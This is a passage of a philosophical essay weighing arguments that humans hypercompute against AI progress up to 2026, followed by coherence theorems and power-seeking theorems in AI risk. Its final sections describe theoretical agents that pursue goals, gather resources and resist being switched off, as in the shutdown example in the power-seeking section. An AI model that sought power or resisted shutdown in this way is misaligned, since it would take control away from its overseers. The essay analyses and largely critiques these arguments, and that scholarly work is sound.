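The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out another gap, which is that each of us may be a consistent machine but unable to find out which one. In that case we could never write down our own G, let alone see that it is true. *Hyperminds*, a survey of arguments against the computational view of the mind, quotes his conclusion that a person who is a Turing machine cannot obey Socrates's instruction to "know thyself".

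Storrs McCall tried to avoid assuming consistency. The G of standard arithmetic is true but has no proof if arithmetic is consistent, and has a proof but is false if it is inconsistent. McCall thought that people could recognise that truth and provability differ in either case, while Turing machines could not. Panu Raatikainen replied by formally deriving the claim for the consistent case, which suggests that a machine can draw the distinction too.

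The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) restates his version in terms of halting, where the relevant sentences are true if a particular computation stops, or if it runs for ever, depending on the sentence. Penrose also tried to explain how human thought could exceed computation. Since a computer can simulate a neuron, he looked inside neurons, at structures called microtubules, and proposed that they host noncomputable processes, which would require new physics. The logician Solomon Feferman found flaws in his treatment of the logic, and Penrose accepted the technical corrections but kept his conclusion.

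Turing anticipated this kind of argument in 1950. He answered that people had "only" stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect is free of such limits (quoted in Clark 2005, *Computation, Aesthetics, and Representation*). According to Rapaport, most logicians still agree with him.

### Bringsjord's own arguments

Bringsjord and Arkoudas (2004), in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds*, agree with critics that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments all fail, and write that others have repeatedly exposed their "fatal flaws". They offer a new argument instead, claiming that since it is mathematically possible that human minds hypercompute, human minds do hypercompute.

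If this argument worked, a proof that hypercomputing people can be described without contradiction would be enough to show that we are such people. Bringsjord still relies on the argument. On the 2026 version of his web page, he recommends it as a "key warmup" for his debate book with Rapaport.

A mathematician who reviewed *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004) reduced it to three statements:

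1. It is mathematically impossible for any Turing machine to solve a certain halting problem.
2. We can imagine a person carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it is mathematically possible for a person to solve that problem.
3. People's computing ability therefore exceeds that of Turing machines.

In this form, the argument has the same fault as a familiar fallacy about bachelors. No bachelor can be married, and Tom could be married, but Tom may still be a bachelor, because he would have stopped being one if he had married. Similarly, a person who could carry out infinitely many steps would not be a Turing machine, but real people may be unable to do so.

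Bringsjord could close this gap by adding that computing power is essential to a mind, so that nothing with only the power of a Turing machine could ever have had more. But it is just as consistent to suppose that human minds are Turing machines, and if their power is essential to them, the same argument would show that they are. The two conclusions contradict each other, so under this assumption one or both of the consistent suppositions must be impossible, and the consistency proof doesn't show which. The reviewer concluded that it is "certainly possible" for a person to find the argument "less than convincing".

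Bringsjord and colleagues at his laboratory published another argument, based on a puzzle called the *busy beaver*. Take every Turing machine with n internal states that uses only the symbols 0 and 1, and start each one on a blank tape. Some never stop. Among those that do, Σ(n) is the largest number of 1s that any machine leaves behind. No Turing machine can compute Σ(n) for every n. The argument has three premises, which *Hyperminds* sets out in symbols:

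1. People have determined the values from Σ(1) to Σ(6).
2. For any limit on the size of a Turing machine, there is some n from which point on no machine within that limit can determine Σ(n).
3. A person who can determine Σ(n) can also determine Σ(n + 1).

A person could determine every value by applying the third premise repeatedly. This would contradict the second premise if people were Turing machines of limited size.

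The third premise is the weak point. Anyone who thinks that people are Turing machines will expect them to get stuck somewhere, and six successes at the start of the list do not show that they won't. Programmers have also designed a Turing machine with fewer than 1,000 states that stops only if standard set theory is inconsistent. To work through all machines of that size, a person would have to establish that set theory is consistent, which set theory cannot do for itself. The busy beaver argument therefore has the same difficulty as Lucas's.

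Bringsjord and his colleagues foresaw the objection that their premise lets people solve any problem eventually. They replied that even infinite-time Turing machines have limits, and that people share those limits. This answers the objection, but it is not evidence that the premise is true. In *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds* (2005), they call their argument "formidable, not conclusive".

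Bringsjord and Zenzen argue in their book *Superminds* that people process information in ways that only hypercomputers could, and that engineers may never be able to build such devices. According to a review of *Superminds* (2003), one of its main arguments is that people engage in "infinitary reasoning", which no Turing machine can carry out.

Mathematicians reason about infinite objects using finite proofs. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes a few lines. Bringsjord (2009), in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, relies on the fact that people study functions no Turing machine can compute, sometimes in notations too rich for a machine's languages. But studying such a function is different from computing it. In 1984 Robert Boyer and J Moore used a computer program to check a proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, and the program did not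 need to solve the halting problem to do this. Bringsjord could reply that the program did not understand the proof, but understanding is a separate issue from computing power.

His other evidence in 2009 was that machines still failed the test of René Descartes, who predicted in the seventeenth century that no machine would use language as people do or act sensibly in every situation. This was weak evidence for hypercomputation even then, because machines would also have failed if human intelligence were computable but hard to program. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1.

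### What hypercomputation would need from physics

The arguments so far try to show by reasoning alone that people hypercompute. Another approach is to look for a physical process that would let them do it. In *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, Müller (2011) observes that every existing proposal involves something infinite, such as infinitely many steps, unlimited memory or perfectly precise measurement.

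A brain that tried to do each step in half the time of the one before would fail almost at once. If the first step took half a second, the tenth would take about a thousandth of a second, which is roughly how long a nerve impulse lasts, and infinitely many faster steps would still remain.

Müller thinks a deeper problem is that infinitely many steps don't determine a machine's final output. The philosopher James Thomson raised the same problem with a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times in two minutes, asking whether it is on or off at the end. Benacerraf answered that the description doesn't settle this, because there is no last switch. Hamkins and Lewis solved the problem for infinite-time Turing machines by adding a rule for the limit state. Mathematicians are free to add such a rule, but a physical machine needs some cause that puts it into the right state. Müller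 argues that adding a device to do this leads to contradictory results, and concludes that such machines are impossible in the actual world.

Other proposals rely on precision. Suppose the length of a rod, as a fraction of a metre, had binary digits that listed the answers to the halting problem, with 1 for each program that stops. Someone who could measure the rod perfectly could read off every answer. But reading the hundredth digit would require accuracy of about one part in 10<sup>30</sup>. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever made, reach about one part in 10<sup>18</sup>, or 60 binary digits. Neurons are far noisier. Even a perfect measurement would be useless without a reason to think the rod had those digits.

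A third group of proposals uses general relativity. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, a computer can run forever along one path through spacetime while an observer on another path receives its result after a finite wait. Nobody suggests that this happens in the human brain.

None of this proves that hypercomputation is physically impossible. The philosopher P. Cotogno argued that logic rules it out, but *On the possibility, or otherwise, of hypercomputation* finds an error in the argument. A function that one class of machines cannot compute may still be computable by a wider class. Müller also sees little hope of proving hypercomputation contradictory. In *Can somebody explain this to me?*, an online discussion, a contributor notes that critics have mostly attacked particular designs and that a good general argument is harder to find. Syropoulos (2009), in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*,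 is more hopeful and holds that some designs do not conflict with known physics. But even if physics permits such a design somewhere in the universe, it does not follow that any process in the brain works that way.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, points out that nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer could physically exist, and warns against inferring hypercomputation from questions that no program can answer. In Conway's Game of Life, squares on a grid turn on and off according to simple rules. No program can determine in every case whether a pattern will eventually settle down, yet an ordinary computer can run the game one step at a time. Similarly, there may be questions about a brain's future that no program can answer, even if a program could simulate the brain's activity moment by moment.

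### The finite record of a human life

People give only finitely many answers in a lifetime, however their minds work. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years produces about 470 million words, which would fit on a memory stick. Some Turing machine has that list built in and can print it. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) uses a similar point against defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost every cognitive task that a person can. The commenter argues that a large enough look-up table could, in principle, do those tasks.

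To stand in for a person in conversation, the table would also need answers to questions that nobody asked. After 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible conversations. The total number is still finite if people live for a limited time and can distinguish only finitely many inputs.

It follows that nothing a person says or does could *prove* that they hypercompute, and that a machine would never strictly need hypercomputation to match a person's behaviour over a lifetime. Both results are useful against Bringsjord, since P1 is about what machines can do.

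However, the objection does not show that people are Turing machines. A real halting oracle that worked for 80 years would also leave a finite list of answers, which some Turing machine could print. The objection also does not show that engineers could ever build the right machine. They would have to find a program that gives good answers without knowing the list in advance, and the mere existence of a correct table does not help them do that. Like the hypercomputing-humans model, the look-up table shows that something is mathematically possible but is not evidence about engineering.

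A finite record can still be evidence. Thousands of correct answers to hard halting questions would support hypercomputation, but the actual record points the other way. Mind Matters (2019), an outlet sympathetic to the idea, lists among the objections that a halting oracle could solve many problems that people cannot. An oracle could also have settled Fermat's Last Theorem with a single answer about whether a program that searches for counterexamples ever halts, while mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

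Defenders can say that people have only a weak or unreliable ability to go beyond what a Turing machine can compute. But the weaker that ability is, the less reason there is to think that a machine without it would fall short of human intelligence.

### Rapaport's side of the debate

In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport makes the case for AI without trying to prove that people are Turing machines. He defines AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, so AI researchers only have to find computable ways of getting the results that brains get, not show that the brain is a computer.

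The difference is clearest in Rapaport's reply to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, who doubts that digital computers can reproduce an ancient kind of spatial insight. Sloman asks how the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid change when someone slices off one corner. For a cube, they go from 8, 12 and 6 to 10, 15 and 7, and many people can work this out by picturing the cut. Rapaport answers that a computer doesn't have to picture anything, as long as it can reach the answer.

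He sees no logical reason to expect AI to fail, because he thinks only a mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such proof is generally accepted. The only possible exception he allows is consciousness, though he suggests that conscious experience may be a feature of how brains are built and inessential to cognition.

Rapaport's argument is a strong answer to anyone who claims to have proved AI impossible, but it is a weaker guide to how likely AI is. He demands a proof that AI cannot succeed before anyone may doubt it, and from the lack of such a proof he concludes that there is "no reason to believe" that AI will fail. But people could have other good reasons to doubt that a project will succeed, such as a long run of failures. Bringsjord makes a similar mistake when he demands a proof that AI will succeed before anyone may believe it.

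Rapaport also makes his own demand very hard to meet. He points out that "cognition" is an informal notion, and that nobody can prove anything mathematical about it without first replacing it with a precise one. Critics could always dispute whether the replacement was the right one. His more modest claim, that the computability of cognition is a good working hypothesis, fits the evidence better.

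### Landgrebe and Smith's claim that general AI is impossible

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue against P1. They claim that no machine will ever achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), because nobody will ever obtain the mathematical models that engineers would need. They describe this claim as "modal and universal". They are materialists, and they do not say that the brain computes anything a Turing machine cannot.

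Their reason is that human beings and their surroundings are *complex systems*, whose elements keep changing how they interact. Such systems are often *non-ergodic*, which means the average over time for a single case can differ from the average over many cases. They illustrate this with a gamble in which each toss of a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. On average, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round. If a player starts with £100, the average across all possible outcomes after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 52p.

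Engineers fit a machine learning system to past examples, and the usual guarantee that it will do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, because situations keep arising that differ from anything in the past. They conclude that good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

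This is a fair point about guarantees, but they infer much more from it. Without the assumption, good results in training no longer guarantee success, but the system may still succeed, just as people may still create AI even if P1 has a countermodel. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, and they need a further argument that no machine could.

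They also reject the argument that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system. They reply that the computability of physics is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody could measure. The measurement problem would be decisive if thought depended on the state of every particle, but the brain emulation Chalmers had in mind works at the level of cells and their connections. That is still extremely difficult but requires far less information.

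Rapaport objected to the 2023 edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book on the grounds that new mathematical techniques might succeed where current ones fail. That objection applies here too. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever explain the motion of the planets. Rapaport also notes that the experts Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems call those systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that people will never understand them.

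His other main objection is that AGI does not need a perfect model. In discussing self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. An AI system also doesn't have to copy any particular brain, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it.

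In their 2026 article, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the relevant simulation may be possible in principle but say that the models are unobtainable in practice. Their claim is therefore about engineering, and evidence can support or undermine it. A forecaster who finds it persuasive should lower their credence in P1. But it doesn't support the hypercomputing-humans model, because Landgrebe and Smith explain the failure of AI without assuming that humans hypercompute.

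### The probability of the whole model

A reader may still give some credence to the claim that people hypercompute, but the model also requires that AI systems, and the process of building them, stay within what Turing machines can do. For P1 to be false in its ordinary sense, science, conversation and planning must also depend on hypercomputation.

The claim about the building process is awkward because the builders are people. If people hypercompute, they must somehow never use this ability in their engineering. They must also be unable to copy the process in their own heads into a machine, which Chalmers saw no reason to assume. Bringsjord could answer that engineers might be unable to copy something nonphysical, since *Superminds* concludes that people either have properties that can't be reduced to physical ones or are not physical objects at all. But then the model also depends on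 a controversial theory of the mind.

The table gives illustrative credences for a sceptical reader and for one sympathetic to Bringsjord. Each credence is conditional on the suppositions above it being true.

| Supposition | Sceptic's credence | Product so far | Sympathiser's credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People hypercompute | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI systems stay within what Turing machines can do | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
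| The process of building AI does too | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Science, conversation and planning depend on hypercomputation | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Whatever numbers a reader chooses, the product can't be higher than their credence that people hypercompute. The sceptic considers the whole model 20 times less probable than that claim, and the sympathiser considers it about four times less probable. If a forecaster had estimated a probability of 0.6 for human-level AI by 2100 without allowing for the model, the sceptic's figure would lower that estimate to 0.5994, and the sympathiser's would lower it to about 0.53.

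## What AI's record since 2012 did to each part of the argument

In 2012, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello argued against P1, the premise that people will create human-level AI. They offered a consistency proof, the possibility that people hypercompute, and some observations about what machines could not do. The observations were about real machines, so fourteen years of progress have tested them.

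### The machines of 2012 and 2026

They observed that a sharp toddler communicated far better than any computer, that no machine could solve programming problems as well as a mediocre novice, and that none could turn the mathematical description of a number function into a program that computes it, even for functions from introductory classes. They saw "paralysis when stacked against the capability of humans" rather than steady advance.

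Many researchers were also disappointed with the machines of the time. In *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, published in the same book, Horvitz and Selman (2012) described a 2009 meeting of leading AI researchers and wrote that people in the field openly called progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote in their abstract that facts like the one about the toddler count against the Singularity. If failure at a task is evidence against human-level AI, then success at it must be evidence for human-level AI.

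AI caught up with the toddler years ago. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng steered dozens of AI agents through a large mathematical project with remarks such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Anthropic also reports that in an earlier project, its model Claude offered to write up its findings as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

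Programmers now test machines on work far beyond a novice's. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test for which more than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks based on the open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. It measures whether a maintainer would accept the machine's code into the project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, code that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) applies the same standard, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The best models still lose about half the marks, but a mediocre novice would probably get hardly any.

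No machine will ever pass the third test for every number function, but AI systems now routinely write programs for beginners' exercises, such as counting the primes up to a given number.

They also do something similar at a much higher level in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The statement of a theorem acts as a precise mathematical specification, and writing a proof means writing a program that meets it, although these programs do not usually calculate numbers.

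### Mathematics that computers have checked

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years, but Peng's agents did it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of code and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, according to Anthropic.

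Another project dealt with the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The human proof that classifies them runs to about 15,000 pages. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one contributor thought it "would be hopeless trying to get humans" to translate so long a proof, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Less than two years later, *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) announced that dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff had finished the translation in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

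In both projects, people had already found the main ideas, but they had not done so for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs checked its logic.

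Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper proves that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

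*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky added that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035. The proof is therefore a good answer to anyone who suspects that AI companies publicise whichever famous problems happen to suit their machines. It also avoids Landgrebe and Smith's worry about systems that do well only on data from the past, since nobody had a solution for the machine to copy.

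Vinge complained in his 2012 reply that people call milestones trivial once machines reach them. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello deserve credit for naming their milestones beforehand.

### The empirical support

The three observations were accurate enough about 2012, though Vinge doubted the last one. It was a mistake to treat them as a guide to the rest of the century.

The forecaster who gives human-level AI by 2100 a credence of 0.6 can estimate how much the reversal should raise it. Suppose that in 2012 the forecaster gave machines a 0.7 chance of programming better than a novice by 2026 if human-level AI was coming this century, and a 0.2 chance if it was not. Machines now program better than a novice, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 5.25, and the credence from 0.6 to 0.84. Other starting figures would give other results, but anyone who thought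 the failures of 2012 counted against P1 should now use a ratio above 1.

P1 could still be false. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof does not mean that human-level AI has arrived, because if it had, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the work. But the claim that machines are stuck below the level of toddlers and novices is no longer a reason to doubt P1.

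### The consistency proof

The consistency proof is exactly as good as it was in 2012, because it never mentions what any real machine has achieved.

The consistency proof for the hypercomputing-humans model and the checks on the Riemann hypothesis both rely on set theory. The model is consistent if set theory is. Two of the programs that the Lean and Mathlib communities used for the checks come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, and those guarantees are also relative to set theory. Someone who trusts set theory for the checks therefore has no reason to distrust it for the model.

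The agents that translated Fermat's Last Theorem could probably write the whole derivation in Lean easily, and it would still be correct.

Suppose that AI research had stopped in 2012 and that no machine could yet do a beginner's programming exercise. The consistency proof would again be just as good. In probability theory, irrelevance is mutual, since for any two statements A and B with probabilities above zero, P(A | B) = P(A) exactly when P(B | A) = P(B). So if AI's record should not change our credence that the proof is correct, learning that the proof is correct should not change our credence about AI's record.

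Readers could have worked this out when the chapter appeared. But the proof and the observations seemed to support the same conclusion then, so it was easy to mistake support from the observations for support from the proof. The observations now count against that conclusion, but what the proof shows has not changed.

### A dilemma for the hypercomputing hypothesis

AI's record since 2012 is harder to apply to the hypothesis that people hypercompute and their machines do not, because it is unclear what the hypothesis implies about the work machines can do.

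On one reading, people need hypercomputation for science, mathematics and conversation, so ordinary computers should run into limits in those areas. The model makes P1 false in the ordinary sense of "intelligence" only on this reading, which Bringsjord's arguments from language and reasoning about the infinite also suggest. A computer has now answered the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

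If the hypothesis predicted such limits, its credence should fall. Suppose someone gave it a credence of 0.01 before seeing AI's record. They think that a record this good had a 0.2 chance if the hypothesis is true and a 0.4 chance if it is false. Their new credence is:

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.002 / 0.398 ≈ 0.005

The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger predictions, and for a reader who starts at 0.12, the earlier figure for someone sympathetic to Bringsjord. The chance of the record if the hypothesis is false is 0.4 throughout.

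| What the hypothesis predicted | Chance of the record if it is true | New credence, starting from 0.01 | New credence, starting from 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits on such work | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Some limits | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.064 |
| Severe limits | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.013 |

On the other reading, the hypothesis is only about infinite classes of questions, such as the full halting problem. This is the first row of the table, and AI's record does not count against it because the hypothesis predicts nothing about finite tasks. Every exam, job and research project is finite, so even if people have a power that no machine will ever have, machines could still match them at everything they do.

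A defender could escape the dilemma by naming a limit in advance and waiting to see whether machines get past it. For example, Marcus calls the 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis "hardly elegant", and on the day it appeared a defender might have predicted that machines would never find a short proof of a famous open problem. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces would have refuted that prediction within two weeks. Other limits may last longer, but a defender has to name one before it can add any credence to the hypothesis.

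### Human direction and undecidable problems

A defender's best reply is that people directed some of this work. Marcus writes that the Riemann proof took months of extensive guidance from Alpöge and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Anthropic reports that Claude had worked on the problem earlier and found a related new result, but not a solution.

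People contributed to the Fermat project too. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof by three mathematicians. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project, and they succeeded only after Anthropic switched to a platform designed by Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. But Peng's mathematical advice was limited to occasional remarks about priorities.

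If people hypercompute, then a team that includes a person is not a Turing machine, and its successes might depend on that person's ability to hypercompute. Even a few hints can help a lot. For example, a single number would let an ordinary program match the aliens' black box on a million halting questions.

But the results here are proofs that an ordinary program can check. A computer could list every possible Lean proof in order of length, test each one and eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without human help. That search would take far too long to be practical, so Alpöge's guidance was very valuable, but it saved time rather than making possible something no Turing machine could do. The chapter describes speed by itself as "nothing worth writing home about", so by its own standard this difference should not count for much.

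Human direction matters more for P1 in its ordinary sense. An AI that needs an exceptional mathematician beside it does not yet match that mathematician. Someone who gives Alpöge most of the credit should treat the Riemann proof as weaker evidence about machines and use chances closer together than 0.2 and 0.4. The amount of direction differs greatly from one result to the next, and people can measure it as they give machines harder problems with less help. In 2012, Vinge expected teams of people and computers to become ever more powerful and thought they might lead to the Singularity.

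Bringsjord could also say that none of this is real intelligence. In Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord* (2022), he distinguishes "real AI" from "shallow AI", which he describes as any function from inputs to outputs with "a smidgen of intelligence". But the chapter requires an account of superhuman intelligence in terms of the functions machines can compute. A hypercomputer's extra power consists of computing more of these functions, so if functions from inputs to outputs are shallow, that power is shallow too.

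The other reply, which is correct, is that solving particular problems is different from deciding an undecidable class of problems. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches for a counterexample, never halts. A proof of it therefore settles one halting question, and no finite number of such proofs would solve the halting problem.

However, this reply returns the defender to the second reading of the hypothesis, which predicts nothing about finite tasks. It also applies equally to people, who have settled many particular halting questions and failed at others, including this one, which they worked on for 167 years. Nobody has shown that people can decide the whole class, so a machine does not have to do so to match them.

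## AI claims stated as theorems, which one counterexample can refute

The hypercomputing-humans model did little to weaken Good's and Chalmers's arguments because they had only called human-level AI probable. People have made much stronger claims about AI, such as that it is mathematically necessary that every capable agent behaves in a certain way, that no machine can feasibly learn to think like a person from data, and that no general AI can stay safe in the long run. One consistent counterexample refutes a claim of this kind, even if nobody expects it to come true. A weaker claim about what usually happens may survive, but it needs evidence.

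### Coherence and expected utility

An agent maximises expected utility if it assigns every outcome a number (its utility) and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Many people who write about AI risk have argued that any highly capable AI must behave as if it did this. They cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that all other agents are liable to follow *dominated* strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. They reason that an advanced AI would not make such mistakes, so it would have to maximise expected utility.

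The usual illustration is a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one it prefers. If the agent starts with an apple, a trader can charge it a penny to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. The agent then has an apple again but is three pence poorer.

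In discussions of AI risk, people tend to picture an expected utility maximiser as relentlessly pursuing a goal, gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that a maximiser need not behave this way, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if the utility function assigns 1 to histories of the world in which the robot always does exactly what it is built to do, and 0 to all others.

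This works only if the utility function covers whole histories. A robot built to maximize its number of twitches might guard its power supply and collect spare parts. Shah's robot does neither, and if it breaks down, the function assigns maximum utility to a history in which it breaks down at that moment.

The twitching robot is a counterexample to the claim that maximising expected utility entails pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the point. Shah did not expect companies to build such robots. He thought people probably would build AI that pursues goals, because they would find it useful rather than because a theorem required it.

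Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued for the weaker claim that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals. One reason to expect such a push is that developers usually grade AI systems on results, so training tends to remove behaviour that loops without making progress. This reason is plausible and testable, but it depends on how people train AI, which no theorem about preferences establishes.

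### Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputed that these theorems exist. The best-known candidate, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not mention dominated strategies. Thornley checked the other cited theorems and found that none was a coherence theorem.

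The most important axiom here is *completeness*, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be indifferent between them. Thornley describes a third possibility, a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

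Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the others. No utility function fits these preferences. The agent would prefer whichever of A and B had the higher utility, so with no preference between them, their utilities would have to be equal. The same holds for A− and B. A and A− would then have the same utility, which contradicts the agent's preference for A.

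Now suppose the agent can take A or turn it down for a choice between B and A−.

| First choice | Second choice | Result | Has it given up something it prefers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | None | A | No |
| Turn down A | Take B | B | No |
| Turn down A | Take A− | A− | Yes, A |

The agent's preferences alone do not rule out the last row, a sure loss. But Thornley's agent also follows a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so if it turns down A, it takes B. The rule does not make it act against its preferences, because it does not prefer A− to B. The agent avoids the sure loss even though it cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

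Thornley argues that the rule works more generally if the agent's preferences are transitive and it can see what choices are coming. Suppose the rule forbade X because the agent likes it less than A, and the agent likes the only other option, Y, even less than X. Since its preferences are transitive, the agent would like both options less than A, so it would have seen this in advance and taken A.

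The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, objected that the agent has no reason to follow the rule. By the second choice, A is no longer available, and Gustafsson holds that only the options an agent can still reach should affect what it does. Thornley replied that this may be a good point about what rationality requires, but the argument about AI is a prediction. An AI with a good memory might follow the rule whether or not philosophers think it should. Gustafsson also noted that an agent can escape the money pump by having complete preferences. That is true, but the argument for maximisation fails unless completeness is the only escape.

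Another critic complained that Thornley's title was as misleading as "there are no voting impossibility theorems" would be, because the cited theorems are real and do concern coherence. Thornley answered that people may use the word as they like, but that none of the theorems establishes the premise about dominated strategies.

Another objection is that the rule gradually fills in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down A and taken B, it acts as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley agreed, but said the agent would act as if its preferences were complete only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen.

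The countermodel refutes the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. An agent whose preferences run in a circle between apples, bananas and cherries may well still lose out in a market full of clever traders. It is less clear how much pressure a real AI would face to be coherent. It might meet few traders able to exploit it, and working out a preference between every pair of options takes time and computing power. Both affect how coherent we should expect AI to be, but neither makes perfect coherence inevitable.

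### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other theorems concern what agents with goals will do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall Marvin Minsky's suggestion that an AI set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet, people included, into computers. Turner and colleagues claim that under certain conditions seeking power is the best strategy for most goals, not that every agent must seek it.

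Their agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, a simple model with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state and collects a reward that depends on the state. It can see which state it is in and always behaves optimally. They measure a state's power by the reward an optimal agent could go on to collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

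Here, "most" reward functions means most of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to the states. Suppose a far-sighted agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and the four rewards are all different. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. More generally, if one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

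The theorem therefore allows for agents that want to be switched off, and six of the 24 arrangements produce one. Turner and colleagues also note that real environments are usually only partly visible and that trained systems, even superhuman ones, rarely behave optimally, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise anyway. They do not show when an agent that seeks power would take it from others, and they note that designers do not choose rewards at random.

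### Dreamland and the counting of reward functions

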